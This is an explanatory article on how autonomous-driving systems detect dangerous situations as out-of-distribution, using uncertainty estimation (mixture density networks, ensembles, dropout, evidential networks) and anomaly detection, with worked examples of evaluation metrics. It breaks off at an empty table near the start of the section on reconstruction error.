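# Detecting dangerous driving as out-of-distribution: uncertainty estimation and anomaly detection in autonomous vehicles

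## What does it mean to call dangerous driving out-of-distribution?

Autonomous vehicles that learn to drive from recordings are trained mostly on good driving. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising, while the car is moving, that the current situation is unlikely to have come from the process that produced those recordings. Some researchers use it to look for danger, because they expect a reckless lane change or a near-collision to look unlike almost anything in recordings of competent driving. A component called a monitor tracks the driving system as it runs and gives each moment a risk score.

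The ego vehicle (the vehicle carrying the sensors and driving software) is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway, forty metres behind a lorry. A car overtakes on the left, pulls into the gap eight metres ahead of the ego vehicle, and brakes. At 100 km/h, the ego vehicle covers eight metres in less than a third of a second. Its driving model learned from people who kept their distance, in traffic where most others did the same. The model will still output a command, because a neural network returns an output for any input of the right size, and the command may not reveal that the training recordings contained no case like this one.

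### What the driving model learns

The model's input is often a list of numbers that earlier software has extracted from sensor data. *From Imitation to Optimization* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of recorded traffic. At each time step, its model receives the speed, acceleration and rate of turning of the car it controls; the position, velocity, heading and size of the fifteen nearest road users; the fifty nearest points along lane centrelines; and some details of the route, crossings and traffic rules ahead. It outputs an acceleration and a steering angle.

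*Towards Defensive Autonomous Driving* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2021), the Seoul National University study that introduced the R3 Driving Dataset of staged dangerous manoeuvres, uses a smaller version with 33 input numbers. Thirty describe up to five surrounding vehicles, with six numbers for each: the distance ahead, the distance to the side, the relative angle, the speed, the acceleration and the rate of turning. The other three are the ego vehicle's speed, its deviation from the lane and its current manoeuvre decision. The output is an acceleration and an angular velocity (how fast the car turns), which is similar to a steering command. The car that cuts in on the motorway would enter such a model as six of the input numbers, with an unusually small distance ahead and an angle that does not match the lane.

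Larger "end-to-end" systems learn the whole process of turning camera images or laser scans into a driving plan. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these systems and describes a move from direct steering commands towards waypoints and trajectories, which set out a path for the next few seconds that a separate controller follows.

Imitation learning teaches the network which output to produce for each input. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes the training data as trajectories of state-action pairs, each recording a situation and what the expert did in it. The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning. The network predicts an action for each recorded state, and training adjusts its weights to shrink the gap between that action and the expert's. Guillen-Perez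 minimises the average squared gap. The recordings show where the car went but not what the driver did with the controls, so Guillen-Perez first infers the acceleration and steering angle that would have caused each change in the car's motion.

Only recorded states contribute to that average. Training therefore barely constrains the model's output in states far from all of them, and the output there depends on how the model happens to extrapolate.

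The car can reach such states through its own errors. A small steering error moves it slightly off the expert's line, where there is less training data and the next error is likely to be larger. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains this drift, which is usually called covariate shift. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) cites Ross and Bagnell's classic result that the total error of behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the drive's length, because a longer drive has more chances for a first mistake and more time for each mistake to lead to others. Engineers have long tried to reduce this problem by broadening the training data. For PilotNet, a camera-to-steering network, NVIDIA added artificially shifted and rotated views so that the network had examples of recovering from a bad position. These views help with the ego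 vehicle's own deviations, but they add no recordings of other drivers cutting in.

### Two distributions

Oh and colleagues treat the state-action pairs in expert demonstrations, which are recordings of competent, safe driving, as samples from an expert driving distribution. Abnormal demonstrations record unsafe or unskilled driving, whether staged, simulated or captured in traffic, and their pairs are treated as samples from a different distribution. Expert data are then in-distribution and abnormal data are out-of-distribution (OOD), so telling safe from dangerous driving becomes OOD detection. This approach is attractive because, in principle, a detector needs to learn only the expert distribution, and nobody has to list the dangers beforehand.

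A lot rests on that step, and it helps to write the distribution out. For a state *s* and an action *a*,

*p(s, a) = p(s) × p(a | s)*

where *p(s)* is how often the situation arises and *p(a | s)* is how often the driver responds to it with that action. A driver who yanks the wheel on an empty road produces a common state with a very improbable action. In the motorway case the ego driver may respond perfectly, and the pair is improbable all the same, because the state is. The study attributes abnormal demonstrations to "an abnormal driving policy", which suits the yanked wheel. In the cut-in the abnormal policy belongs to somebody in another car. The difference has a practical side: a detector that receives only the state cannot register a bad action until the action has altered the state, for instance by carrying the car over a lane line.

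Two distributions can also differ and still overlap heavily. The first seconds of a dangerous overtaking maneuver look much like the first seconds of a safe one, so if the label "abnormal" covers the whole recording, a detector has to separate moments that may be identical. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* points out that expert demonstrations are often imperfect. If the experts habitually tailgate, tailgating is in-distribution.

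Whether a situation is out-of-distribution also depends on what it is compared with. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish the conditions a system was designed for, its operational design domain, from the part of that domain the model has learned. Their example is a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the design domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but appears in too few training images for the model to learn it. Training can also fail to teach the model a particular sign even when the data were adequate. Cut-ins are like the rare European sign. They happen on any motorway and no engineer would exclude them from the design domain, so they are out-of-distribution only because the recordings lack them. Adding a few thousand to the training set would make them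 in-distribution, but the car eight metres ahead would be just as dangerous.

Bogdoll's dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2025), collects incompatible definitions of "anomaly", "outlier", "corner case" and "OOD". Hodge and colleagues use "OOD detection" in a general sense that covers anomaly, novelty and outlier detection. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes trajectory-related problems from perception-related ones. In these terms, dangerous driving is mainly trajectory-related, because it involves familiar road users moving in unfamiliar ways, whereas finding unknown objects in camera images is perception-related.

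### What a monitor has to find

"Dangerous situation" can mean the ego vehicle's own bad driving, dangerous behaviour by other drivers, or a situation in which the driving model will make a mistake. A monitor that detects one of these well may be useless for detecting another.

The ego vehicle's own bad driving, such as weaving, straddling two lanes or braking hard for no reason, shows in its motion. In research recordings a human driver produces this behavior, but on the road the driving software would, so the monitor is in effect checking the system it is attached to.

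Dangerous behaviour by other drivers shows up in the positions and speeds of surrounding vehicles, and the standard example is the cut-in. Oh and colleagues distinguished ego-driver problems from surrounding-driver problems after seeing their results, and they credit a different method with detecting each kind.

A model's mistakes are harder to classify, because they can happen when nothing on the road is unusual. Bogdoll calls these mistakes internal anomalies and calls unusual events around the car external anomalies. A pedestrian in a costume that was not in the training data can be both, if the model fails to detect the person. An ordinary pedestrian whom the model cannot classify as standing or moving is only an internal anomaly. To look for such failures, Bogdoll trained a second model for the same laser-scan task in a different way and examined where the two models disagreed. The failures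 occurred most often in situations that seemed normal, so a detector of strange scenes may not reliably detect model errors.

Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, have the same aim for trajectory predictors, the software that forecasts where surrounding vehicles will go. They describe the failures as often silent, meaning that accuracy falls sharply while the forecast paths stay plausible on the map and the predictor's reported uncertainty does not rise. In highway recordings, they found that prediction errors alternate between a low mode and a high mode, and that abrupt manoeuvres such as cut-ins typically trigger the high one.

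So far this agrees with the motorway case. But Guo and Su count the alternation as normal, and their detector is meant to raise an alarm only when the overall pattern of errors changes, as it might at a snow-covered junction when the training data had little or no snow. A cut-in that Oh and colleagues would call out-of-distribution can therefore be, for Guo and Su, an in-distribution event with a large error. Both usages are valid, but Oh and colleagues apply the term to state-action pairs, while Guo and Su apply it to a stream of prediction errors. The term has no fixed meaning until an author names the quantity and the reference data.

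Some monitors check for danger without measuring how unusual the scene is. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) mentions hazard monitors that compare the planned path with the predicted movements of nearby road users and hand control to a fallback controller if the two conflict. Such a monitor can intervene in an ordinary scene if the plan is bad.

### Unsure and unusual

Two families of method produce the risk score in most of what follows.

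Uncertainty estimation scores a situation by how uncertain a model's prediction is in a driving task, such as choosing the ego vehicle's next action or forecasting its neighbours' paths. The researcher either has the model give a range of answers instead of one or trains several copies and compares their answers. Behind the lorry, the answers should mostly agree on holding speed and staying in lane. With a car suddenly eight metres ahead, some answers might be hard braking and others carrying on, and the spread between them becomes the score. The score is useful only if the spread is wide where the model is likely to be wrong. Guo and Su warn that the calibration of these methods assumes training data that represent operating conditions, so under a severe shift the model can be wrong while its estimated uncertainty stays low.

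Anomaly detection scores a situation by how far it departs from a learned model of normal data. The detector does not need to be trained on a driving task. For example, a network might learn to compress and reconstruct descriptions of normal traffic, and the score for a new scene would be the error in its reconstruction. In the cut-in, the combination of a tiny gap, a high speed and a neighbouring vehicle at an angle to the lane does not fit the model of normal traffic. The score does not indicate what the ego vehicle should do next or whether the driving model would have handled the situation.

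The two scores can conflict. A deserted city road at midday may be rare in the data but very easy to drive. At a very familiar junction where half the experts turned left and half turned right, a model that does not receive the route will still give widely spread predictions.

That junction is a case of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation in the world itself and would remain even with more data of the same kind. Bogdoll's example is a pedestrian's position several seconds from now, which no amount of data on other pedestrians can determine. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more training data could reduce it. Bogdoll's example is a class that is underrepresented in the training data, so the model generalises badly to it. Cut-ins are such a class for a model trained on orderly traffic. Training the model on a thousand cut-ins, each with the expert's response,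 should reduce its uncertainty about how to respond.

Epistemic uncertainty is the useful kind for OOD detection because it should rise where data are sparse, while aleatoric uncertainty can be high even at a busy, well-recorded crossing. Bogdoll notes that the two are difficult to separate in practice. Which uncertainty counts as aleatoric also depends on the model's input. The 33 numbers in the Seoul model don't include indicator lights, so a neighbouring car's next lane change remains partly random given those inputs. A camera that detected the indicator would remove some of that randomness.

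### How to grade a detector

Researchers test a score on frames whose labels they already know. A frame is one time step, and Oh and colleagues recorded ten per second. Suppose a test set has five normal frames and three abnormal ones, and the detector gives them the invented scores below, sorted from highest to lowest. In each row, the two right-hand columns show the results if the alarm goes off for that frame and every frame above it.

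| Score | True label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | abnormal | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| 0.70 | normal | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.60 | abnormal | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.45 | normal | 2/4 | 2/3 |
| 0.40 | abnormal | 3/5 | 3/3 |
| 0.30 | normal | 3/6 | 3/3 |
| 0.20 | normal | 3/7 | 3/3 |
| 0.10 | normal | 3/8 | 3/3 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of abnormal frames that the detector flags. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags three frames, two of them correctly, and misses one abnormal frame, so precision and recall are both two thirds. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 catches the last abnormal frame but also adds a second false alarm.

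Since any single threshold is a choice, papers usually report figures that cover all of them. The commonest is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of abnormal frames caught against the share of normal frames wrongly flagged as the threshold comes down, but there is an easier way to read the area beneath it: AUROC is the probability that a random abnormal frame scores higher than a random normal one. With three abnormal and five normal frames there are fifteen pairs to check. The abnormal frame at 0.90 beats all five normal frames. The one at 0.60 beats four, losing only to 0.70. The one at 0.40 beats three. That makes twelve wins out of fifteen, an AUROC of 0.80. (A tie would count as half a win.)

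A detector that assigns scores at random ranks about half the pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of about 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means that normal frames tend to score higher than abnormal ones. If every score in the table changed sign, the detector would rank three of the fifteen pairs correctly and its AUROC would be 0.20. Oh and colleagues describe results below 0.5 as worse than random selection. That is true of the detector as built, but an AUROC far below 0.5 on a reasonably large test set is also a sign that the score carries information and its direction is reversed. Flipping the sign fixes this only if the score is reversed for every danger of interest. If it is reversed for weaving but not for cut-ins, flipping it improves the detection of weaving and worsens the detection of cut-ins.

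Average precision (AP), which Oh and colleagues report as AUPR, summarises the other two columns. It is usually the mean of the precision values in the rows where a new abnormal frame appears. Here those values are 1, 2/3 and 3/5, so AP is 0.76.

AP, unlike AUROC, depends on prevalence, the share of abnormal cases among all cases tested. Prevalence in the table is 3/8, or 0.375. Replacing each normal frame with ten that have the same score makes the test set a little more like real traffic. The detector then scores the abnormal frame higher in 120 of 150 pairs, so AUROC is still 0.80. But ten normal frames now score 0.70, above two of the three abnormal ones. The precision values become 1, 2/12 and 3/23, and AP drops to 0.43. With the threshold at 0.5, ten of the twelve alarms are false.

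On a large test set, a random ranking has an AP close to the prevalence. (On a set as small as the one in the table, its expected AP is noticeably higher.) An AP of 0.43 would therefore be poor if 40 per cent of the frames were abnormal, but strong if 6 per cent were. This means that two AP figures from test sets with different shares of dangerous driving do not show which detector is better.

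## How does uncertainty estimation flag a dangerous situation?

A driving network trained by ordinary behaviour cloning gives one output for each situation, so a monitor has no spread of outputs to measure. Uncertainty estimation methods create that spread in different ways, and one method can give a high uncertainty score at a junction where another gives a low one.

### Mixture density networks

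The R3 study computes its uncertainty scores with a mixture density network (MDN), a design that Christopher Bishop published in 1994. An MDN outputs a probability distribution over actions, in the form of a weighted sum of *K* Gaussians, the bell-shaped curves of the normal distribution:

*p(y | x) = Σⱼ πⱼ(x) N(y; μⱼ(x), σⱼ²(x))*

Here *x* is the situation and *y* is the action. For each of the *K* Gaussians, or components, the network outputs a weight *πⱼ*, a mean *μⱼ* and a variance *σⱼ²*. The weights are positive and add up to one. Training adjusts the network to give the experts' recorded actions a high probability density under this formula, by minimising the negative logarithm of the density, averaged over the recordings. When some experts brake and others change lane, the network can represent each response with its own component, which a network with a single output cannot do.

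Choi, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Learning from Demonstration Using Mixture Density Networks with Sampling-Free Variance Modeling*, used an MDN to decide when a learned driving policy should hand over to a cautious rule-based one. Two of them, Sungjoon Choi and Songhwai Oh, later worked on the R3 study, which uses the same formulas. These split the variance of the whole mixture into two parts. For a single output such as the turning rate, let *m = Σⱼ πⱼμⱼ* be the mean of the mixture. The distance of an action from *m* is its distance from its own component's mean plus that mean's distance from *m*:

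*y − m = (y − μⱼ) + (μⱼ − m)*

Squaring this gives three terms, which then have to be averaged over component *j*. The first, *(y − μⱼ)²*, averages to the component's own variance *σⱼ²*. The cross term, *2(y − μⱼ)(μⱼ − m)*, averages to zero, because actions drawn from a component lie on average at its mean. The last, *(μⱼ − m)²*, is a constant. Weighting the components and adding them up gives

*V(y | x) = Σⱼ πⱼσⱼ² + Σⱼ πⱼ(μⱼ − m)²*

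The first part is the average width of the components. The second is the between-component variance, which measures how far apart the components' means are. Choi and colleagues link the first to aleatoric uncertainty and the second to epistemic uncertainty, and Oh and colleagues call the two parts by those names.

The R3 study adds a third score, the entropy of the weights, under the name pi-entropy:

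*H = −Σⱼ πⱼ ln πⱼ*

It is zero when one component has all the weight and reaches its maximum, *ln K*, when all weights are equal. It does not depend on the means.

Suppose an MDN with two components predicts a turning rate, and each component has a variance of 0.01 (in rad²/s²).

| Weights | Means (rad/s) | Average component variance | Between-component variance | Weight entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
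| 0.5 and 0.5 | +0.2 and −0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | +0.2 and −0.2 | 0.01 | 0.0144 | 0.325 |

In the first row, the mixture mean is zero and each component lies 0.2 from it, so the between-component variance is 0.2², or 0.04. In the second row, the two components coincide, so the network predicts a single response, going straight on, but the weight entropy is unchanged. This can easily happen in practice, because two identical half-weight Gaussians fit the data exactly as well as one full-weight Gaussian, and training does not favor either. A high weight entropy may therefore be unrelated to the road.

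With two outputs, the formula adds the squared distances for both. A difference of 1 m/s² in acceleration then counts 25 times as much as a difference of 0.2 rad/s in turning rate, unless the engineer rescales the outputs first.

### What the spread between components means

The argument for calling the between-component variance epistemic is that training pulls the components onto the experts' actions where recordings are plentiful, but nothing holds the means together where there are none, so they drift apart. Choi and colleagues tested this on an artificial function of two inputs, after deleting all the training points from one quarter of the input area. The between-component variance rose in the empty quarter, while the estimate from a rival method based on dropout (explained below) hardly changed. The empty quarter stood out better under stronger weight decay, a training penalty that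 keeps the network's weights small.

However, at a familiar fork where half the experts steer left and half steer right, each at 0.2 rad/s, a well-trained MDN puts one component on each branch. Its between-component variance is 0.04, as in the first row of the table. Another million recordings would not reduce this variance, because it reflects real variety among drivers, so the label "epistemic" is wrong here.

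The evidence for this comes from another artificial test in the same paper, where the training points came from a function and its mirror image, so every input had two correct answers and no noise. The between-component variance was high and the average component variance was low. Choi and colleagues treat this pattern as a useful signature, since missing data raised both variances. But heavy measurement noise also raised the average component variance, and in places the between-component variance too, so two high values can mean either noise or missing data. The paper also contradicts itself on how to classify uncertainty between two correct answers. An early passage describes a driver who could pass the car in front on either side as a case of high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty, but the paper's formulas label that choice epistemic.

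Researchers in this field often use terms loosely. *The Road to Safety* (2024), a review of uncertainty methods from Bosch Car Multimedia, points out that some authors define aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible but then compute it with formulas whose results depend on the model.

A high between-component variance means that the network predicts several distinct responses. This may be because it has not learned which response is right, or because more than one is reasonable. The R3 network takes the manoeuvre decision as an input, which should resolve many cases where the car could go left or right. It would not resolve whether to brake or swerve when another car cuts in.

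### Scoring the action as well as the situation

All three MDN scores depend only on *x*, not on the driver's action, so a sudden jerk of the steering wheel does not affect them until it has moved the car. This delay matters less for slow faults such as drifting or straddling two lanes, which show up in the lane deviation that the R3 network receives.

The monitor can score the observed action directly from the MDN's output, using the negative logarithm of the mixture density at that action. At the fork, with components at +0.2 and −0.2 rad/s, steering at +0.2 rad/s scores −0.69 (the score is negative because the density exceeds one). Going straight on, between the branches, scores 0.62. Turning at 0.8 rad/s, which no expert did, scores 17.3. The between-component variance is 0.04 in all three cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

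This check works better for a human driver or a separate planner than for a car driven by the same MDN. That MDN will normally output an action to which it assigns a high density, so the check will pass. The check also relies on the density being right, and there is little reason to trust the density far from the training data.

### How a network can be confidently wrong

*The Road to Safety* cites work in which neural networks made confident but incorrect predictions on inputs that differed enough from their training set. The network outputs both the action and the uncertainty estimate, so both rely on extrapolation when the input is far from the training recordings.

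The mixture weights of an MDN show how this can go wrong. The network produces one unrestricted number per component. The softmax function exponentiates these numbers and divides each result by their sum, so that the weights add up to one. With two components, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 if the unrestricted numbers differ by 1, but 0.99995 and 0.00005 if they differ by 10. In many common networks, the unrestricted numbers change roughly in proportion to the input once it is far from the data, so an extreme input tends to produce a large difference.

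When the component means are ±0.2 rad/s, raising the logit difference from 1 to 10 cuts the between-component variance from 0.031 to 0.000007 and the weight entropy from 0.58 to 0.0005. Both scores fall almost to zero because the input has become more unusual. An eight-metre gap at 100 km/h could have this effect if it led the model to put nearly all the weight on the "hold speed" component.

The design in Choi and colleagues fails in another way. Its hidden units use the tanh function, which levels off at −1 and +1. Once an extreme enough input pushes the units to those limits, moving the input further barely changes the mixture the network returns, and that mixture may be narrow or wide. Choi and colleagues also cap each component's variance at five to keep training stable, which limits how much uncertainty the variances can express.

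None of this means that the score must fail on a cut-in. In the quarter with no training points it rose as hoped. But nothing in the training forces it to rise, so it needs testing on the dangers that matter. (In the R3 study it did best on failed lane-keeping and unstable driving.)

### Ensembles, dropout and evidential networks

A *deep ensemble* relies on the tendency of separately trained networks to extrapolate differently. The engineer trains perhaps five copies of the driving network on the same recordings, each from a different random starting point. In the car, all five process each situation. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and the variance is the epistemic score.

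The variance formula from the MDN still applies, but the sum now runs over whole networks, which changes the result at the fork. If five MDNs have all learned the fork properly, each predicts a mean of zero and a total variance of 0.05 (the sum of the earlier 0.01 and 0.04). The five means coincide, so the variance between networks is zero and the whole 0.05 correctly counts as aleatoric. In a situation that none of them has learned, their means might be 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2 rad/s, which gives a variance between networks of 0.052.

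An ensemble of single-output networks is less reliable. Training on squared error makes each network predict the average of left and right, which at the fork is straight ahead. All five then give the worst answer with no spread between them, so the ensemble doesn't flag the danger. Networks that share their data and design can also extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Five copies require five times the computation and five sets of weights in memory, although they can run in parallel. *The Road to Safety* describes a version that needs less of both, in which the copies share most of their layers and separate only near the output. It also notes that training each copy on a different subset of the data to add variety reduced performance in the paper that introduced deep ensembles.

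*Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of units at each step so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally disable it after training, but in this method they leave it on. They run the same input through the network perhaps 30 or 50 times, with different units missing each time, and use the variance of the outputs as the uncertainty estimate. Memory use is low, but the computation grows with the number of runs. Choi and colleagues measured 48 milliseconds for their mixture density network, which needs one run, and 1,209 milliseconds for dropout with 50 runs. The dropout time far exceeds the 100 milliseconds per decision available to a car that makes ten decisions a second.

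*Evidential networks* try to get both kinds of uncertainty from one run of one network. Marvi, Rist and colleagues (2025), in *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction*, applied the idea to forecasting where other road users will go. For each coordinate of each future position, the network outputs four numbers: *γ*, *ν*, *α* and *β*. The predicted position is *γ*. The other three describe how uncertain the network is about the mean and variance of a Gaussian around that position, and they give

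*aleatoric = β / (α − 1)* and *epistemic = β / ((α − 1)ν)*

The epistemic part is the aleatoric part divided by *ν*, which works like an amount of evidence. With *α* = 2 and *β* = 0.01, the aleatoric part is 0.01. The epistemic part is 0.001 if *ν* is 10 and 0.04 if *ν* is 0.25.

Nobody can label a recording with its true *ν*, so the training loss shapes it indirectly. One term rewards a good fit to the recorded positions. A second multiplies the size of the error by *2ν + α*, so an error is penalised more when the predicted evidence is high. A third pushes the output towards no evidence. In an unfamiliar situation *ν* should be low, but all three terms act only on training data, so the network has to extrapolate *ν* just as it extrapolates the position. Marvi and colleagues also mention research in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates of many models rose and fell together, which suggests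 that such methods may not separate the two well.

### Tests in simulation

In the first driving test of the MDN score, Choi and colleagues placed a virtual car among traffic recorded on US Highway 101. They trained a deliberately aggressive policy that weaved through the traffic at a fixed 90 km/h. The car switched from this policy to a rule-based lane-keeping controller whenever the between-component variance passed a hand-tuned threshold. An ordinary single-output network crashed or left the road in 28.3 per cent of runs, a one-component MDN in 15.1 per cent and a ten-component MDN in 7.6 per cent. There were no collisions when the car could switch to the lane-keeping controller.

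The absence of collisions is weak evidence for the between-component variance, because a car that slows down often enough will avoid collisions whatever triggers the slowing. The cautious rule-based controller also had no collisions in that traffic when it drove the whole way, and switching to it based on the average component variance gave none either. Switching based on the between-component variance was faster, however. The car covered the stretch in 15.8 seconds, compared with 17.5 using the average component variance and 18.5 with the rule-based controller alone, which suggests that the between-component variance is a more selective score.

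*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas et al., 2020) introduces robust imitative planning, which uses an ensemble of networks to evaluate whole plans. Each network gives a candidate path a log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that an expert would drive it in this scene. The risk score is the variance of these values across the ensemble, so it depends on the plan as well as the scene.

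In a made-up example, three networks score how closely a path resembles expert driving, with higher scores meaning a closer match. Path A gets −1, −9 and −8, and path B gets −4, −4 and −5. The variance is 12.7 for A and 0.2 for B. A planner that used only the first network would choose A. The cautious version of robust imitative planning ranks each path by its lowest score, −9 for A and −5 for B, so it chooses B. Variance alone would not flag a path that all three networks score at −9, because the variance would be zero even though every network rates the path as unlike expert driving.

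Filos and colleagues trained their networks on automated driving in one town of the CARLA simulator and tested them on kinds of road that the town lacked. The cautious ensemble planner completed 87 per cent of the unusual turns, 88 per cent of the hills and 42 per cent of the roundabouts without an infraction, compared with 74, 70 and 20 per cent for the same type of planner with a single network. To test the warning signal, they collected 50 crashes for each method and examined the score four seconds before each crash. They judged the ensemble variance a useful detector, but the single network's negative log-likelihood did not work, as one would expect if a single density estimate is unreliable in unfamiliar scenes. However, unfamiliar roads are not the same as dangerous traffic, and ensembles of this kind later scored close to chance on the Shifts dataset of recorded driving.

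*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) gives the fullest comparison of ensembles with dropout. The experiments used the Udacity simulator and DAVE-2, an NVIDIA network that steers from a camera image. The network was trained on more than 32,000 images of sunny driving. The test set contained 265 failures, in most of which the car left the track. Some failures happened in extreme conditions such as night-time snow, some in milder rain, fog or snow, and some in sunshine with faulty networks driving.

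Grewal and colleagues set the alarm threshold using only normal driving. They fitted a curve to the scores from sunny laps and chose a threshold that only a small share of normal windows, such as one in a thousand, should exceed. They then checked whether the score had crossed the threshold one, two or three seconds before each failure. The car drove at 30 mph, and earlier work with the simulator had found that three seconds was enough to prevent a failure at that speed. The table shows averages over the three groups of failures and includes SelfOracle, a detector based on reconstruction error, for comparison.

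| Method | Precision | Recall | Recall 3 s before failure | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 94% | 84% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 94% | 84% | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 37% | 92% | 83% | 13.6 ms |
| Reconstruction error | 60% | 79% | 64% | 12.8 ms |

Dropout found nearly as many failures as the ensembles but raised far more false alarms, and increasing the number of runs from 32 to 128 did not help. Five networks had almost the same recall as fifty. They were also faster than dropout because they ran in parallel on a 16-thread processor. DAVE-2 is tiny by current standards, at about 4.7 megabytes per copy, so these times are a poor guide to the speed of an ensemble of large planners.

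The abstract says that ensembles detected most failures "without any false alarms", but the paper's results do not support this for ensembles small enough to be practical in a car. In extreme conditions, the 5-network and 10-network ensembles had a precision of 42 per cent, so more than half of their alarms were false. Only the 50-network ensemble reached 100 per cent in those conditions. The paper is also unclear about where it counted false alarms. The method section says on sunny laps, but the results section says in anomalous conditions. If the results section is correct, an alarm in heavy snow would count as false whenever the car stayed on the track, even though a warning there seems reasonable.

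I think the recall figures are good evidence that ensemble spread can warn of the ego vehicle's lane-keeping failures. They are not evidence that it can warn of another car cutting in, because the task was to follow a track.

### Trajectory prediction and end-to-end planning

Recent work on uncertainty has moved towards trajectory prediction, where a monitor could in principle detect when a neighbouring car's path becomes hard to predict. Marvi and colleagues trained their evidential network on Argoverse 2, a collection of 250,000 recorded traffic scenes. The network took 5.6 milliseconds per prediction, while methods that run a network repeatedly took almost nine times as long.

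The uncertainty estimates were tested by discarding the most uncertain forecasts step by step and tracking the error of the rest. The area under the resulting error curve, where smaller is better, was 0.32 for the evidential network, 0.34 for the ensemble and 0.40 for dropout. But the area also shrinks when a model makes smaller errors, and the evidential network's best forecast path was off by 0.83 metres on average, compared with 0.91 for the ensemble and 1.06 for dropout. Dividing each area by the corresponding error gives 0.39, 0.37 and 0.38. On these figures, the evidential network forecasts more accurately but is no better than the others at ranking its own forecasts by likely error.

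The final score for each road user also differs from the MDN's in that it does not depend on the distance between the alternative paths. It averages the uncertainty *along* each path and multiplies the result by a measure of how little evidence supports the choice between them. A neighbour who may turn left or right therefore does not get a high score just because the two paths diverge, which avoids the problem with the fork. But the score adds the aleatoric and epistemic parts together, so it does not isolate unfamiliarity either.

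Marvi and colleagues found that high uncertainty in individual scenes was associated with jerky driving, a pedestrian close to a vehicle, and moments when one road user's decision depended on another's. Large errors came mostly from fast cars driving straight, where a small mistake in speed adds up to many metres. This is encouraging for a danger monitor, because the high-uncertainty scenes are much closer to what it should flag. It also means a score can be useful without predicting the size of the error. The experiment used ordinary held-out scenes, so it doesn't show how the score behaves under a real shift.

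*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (Chugh and Dorn, 2026) compares an ensemble against dropout on highD, a dataset of drone recordings from six sites on German highways. The network predicts a mean and a variance for a car's acceleration and turning rate. Many samples are then drawn from these predictions and passed through the equations of motion, which turns uncertainty about the controls into uncertainty about the car's position over the next five seconds. The average error was 0.44 metres with the ensemble and 0.54 metres with dropout.

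On the motorway traffic the models were trained for, the correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error was only 0.33 for the ensemble, 0.34 for dropout and 0.05 for a diffusion-based forecaster. For the ensemble and dropout, a linear fit on the uncertainty would account for about 11% of the variation in error (the square of the correlation). A monitor that raised an alarm at high uncertainty would often flag forecasts that turn out to be accurate and miss some that don't.

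Chugh and Dorn also applied conformal prediction, which enlarges or shrinks the predicted regions until they contain the true position at a chosen rate on held-out data. With a target of 95 per cent, the regions contained the true position 95.4 per cent of the time with the ensemble and 95.7 per cent with dropout. These rates are averages over all traffic, so if cut-ins make up one per cent of the scenes, the regions could miss the true position in every cut-in and still meet the target.

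End-to-end planners have begun to use uncertainty too, though not always the kind that signals unfamiliarity. Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, start from cases in which a camera-based planner drove off the road because its internal map was confident about the wrong area. Their system estimates, for every pixel of a map seen from above, the probability *p* that the surface is drivable and the ambiguity *H* of that estimate, from 0 to 1. Each pixel then gets the safety score

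*S = p(1 − H) + 0.5H*

A pixel with *p* = 0.99 scores 0.95, one with *p* = 0.9 scores 0.71, and one with *p* = 0.5 scores 0.5. The planner rates each candidate path by the lowest score along it and discards any path that crosses non-drivable ground. Ryu and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on the NAVSIM benchmark, including its subsets of difficult and safety-critical scenes.

The uncertainty in this map is aleatoric. It is meant to rise where rain, distance or an obstruction makes the image hard to read, so that the planner can choose a clearer path. If the network confidently mistakes a verge for road because its training data included no similar verge, *p* is high, *H* is low and the verge gets a good score. The score concerns only the surface, so it does not measure uncertainty about what the car in the next lane will do.

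## How does anomaly detection flag a dangerous situation?

An anomaly detector needs a quantity that stays small in normal driving and grows with danger. Researchers have tried several, and each misses some dangers.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses the description of a scene, *x*, into a short list of numbers called the code, and the decoder turns the code back into a copy, *x̂*. Training minimises the difference between the two over recordings of normal driving:

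*L = ‖x − x̂‖²*

The code is too short to hold every detail, so training favours what normal scenes have in common, such as gaps that widen with speed. A new scene's score is its reconstruction error, the difference between the scene and its reconstruction. If a scene breaks the usual pattern, its reconstruction should be distorted, which raises the score. Oh and colleagues used a score of this kind alongside their MDN in the R3 study.

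A code that is too long lets the network copy anything, including a cut-in, while one that is too short distorts normal scenes too. The error also depends on how much there is to copy. In an invented example, a detector receives the distances to up to five cars ahead, with 100 metres standing for an empty slot, and its score is the mean squared error.

| Scene | Distances (m) | Copy (m) | Score |
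|---|---|---|---|
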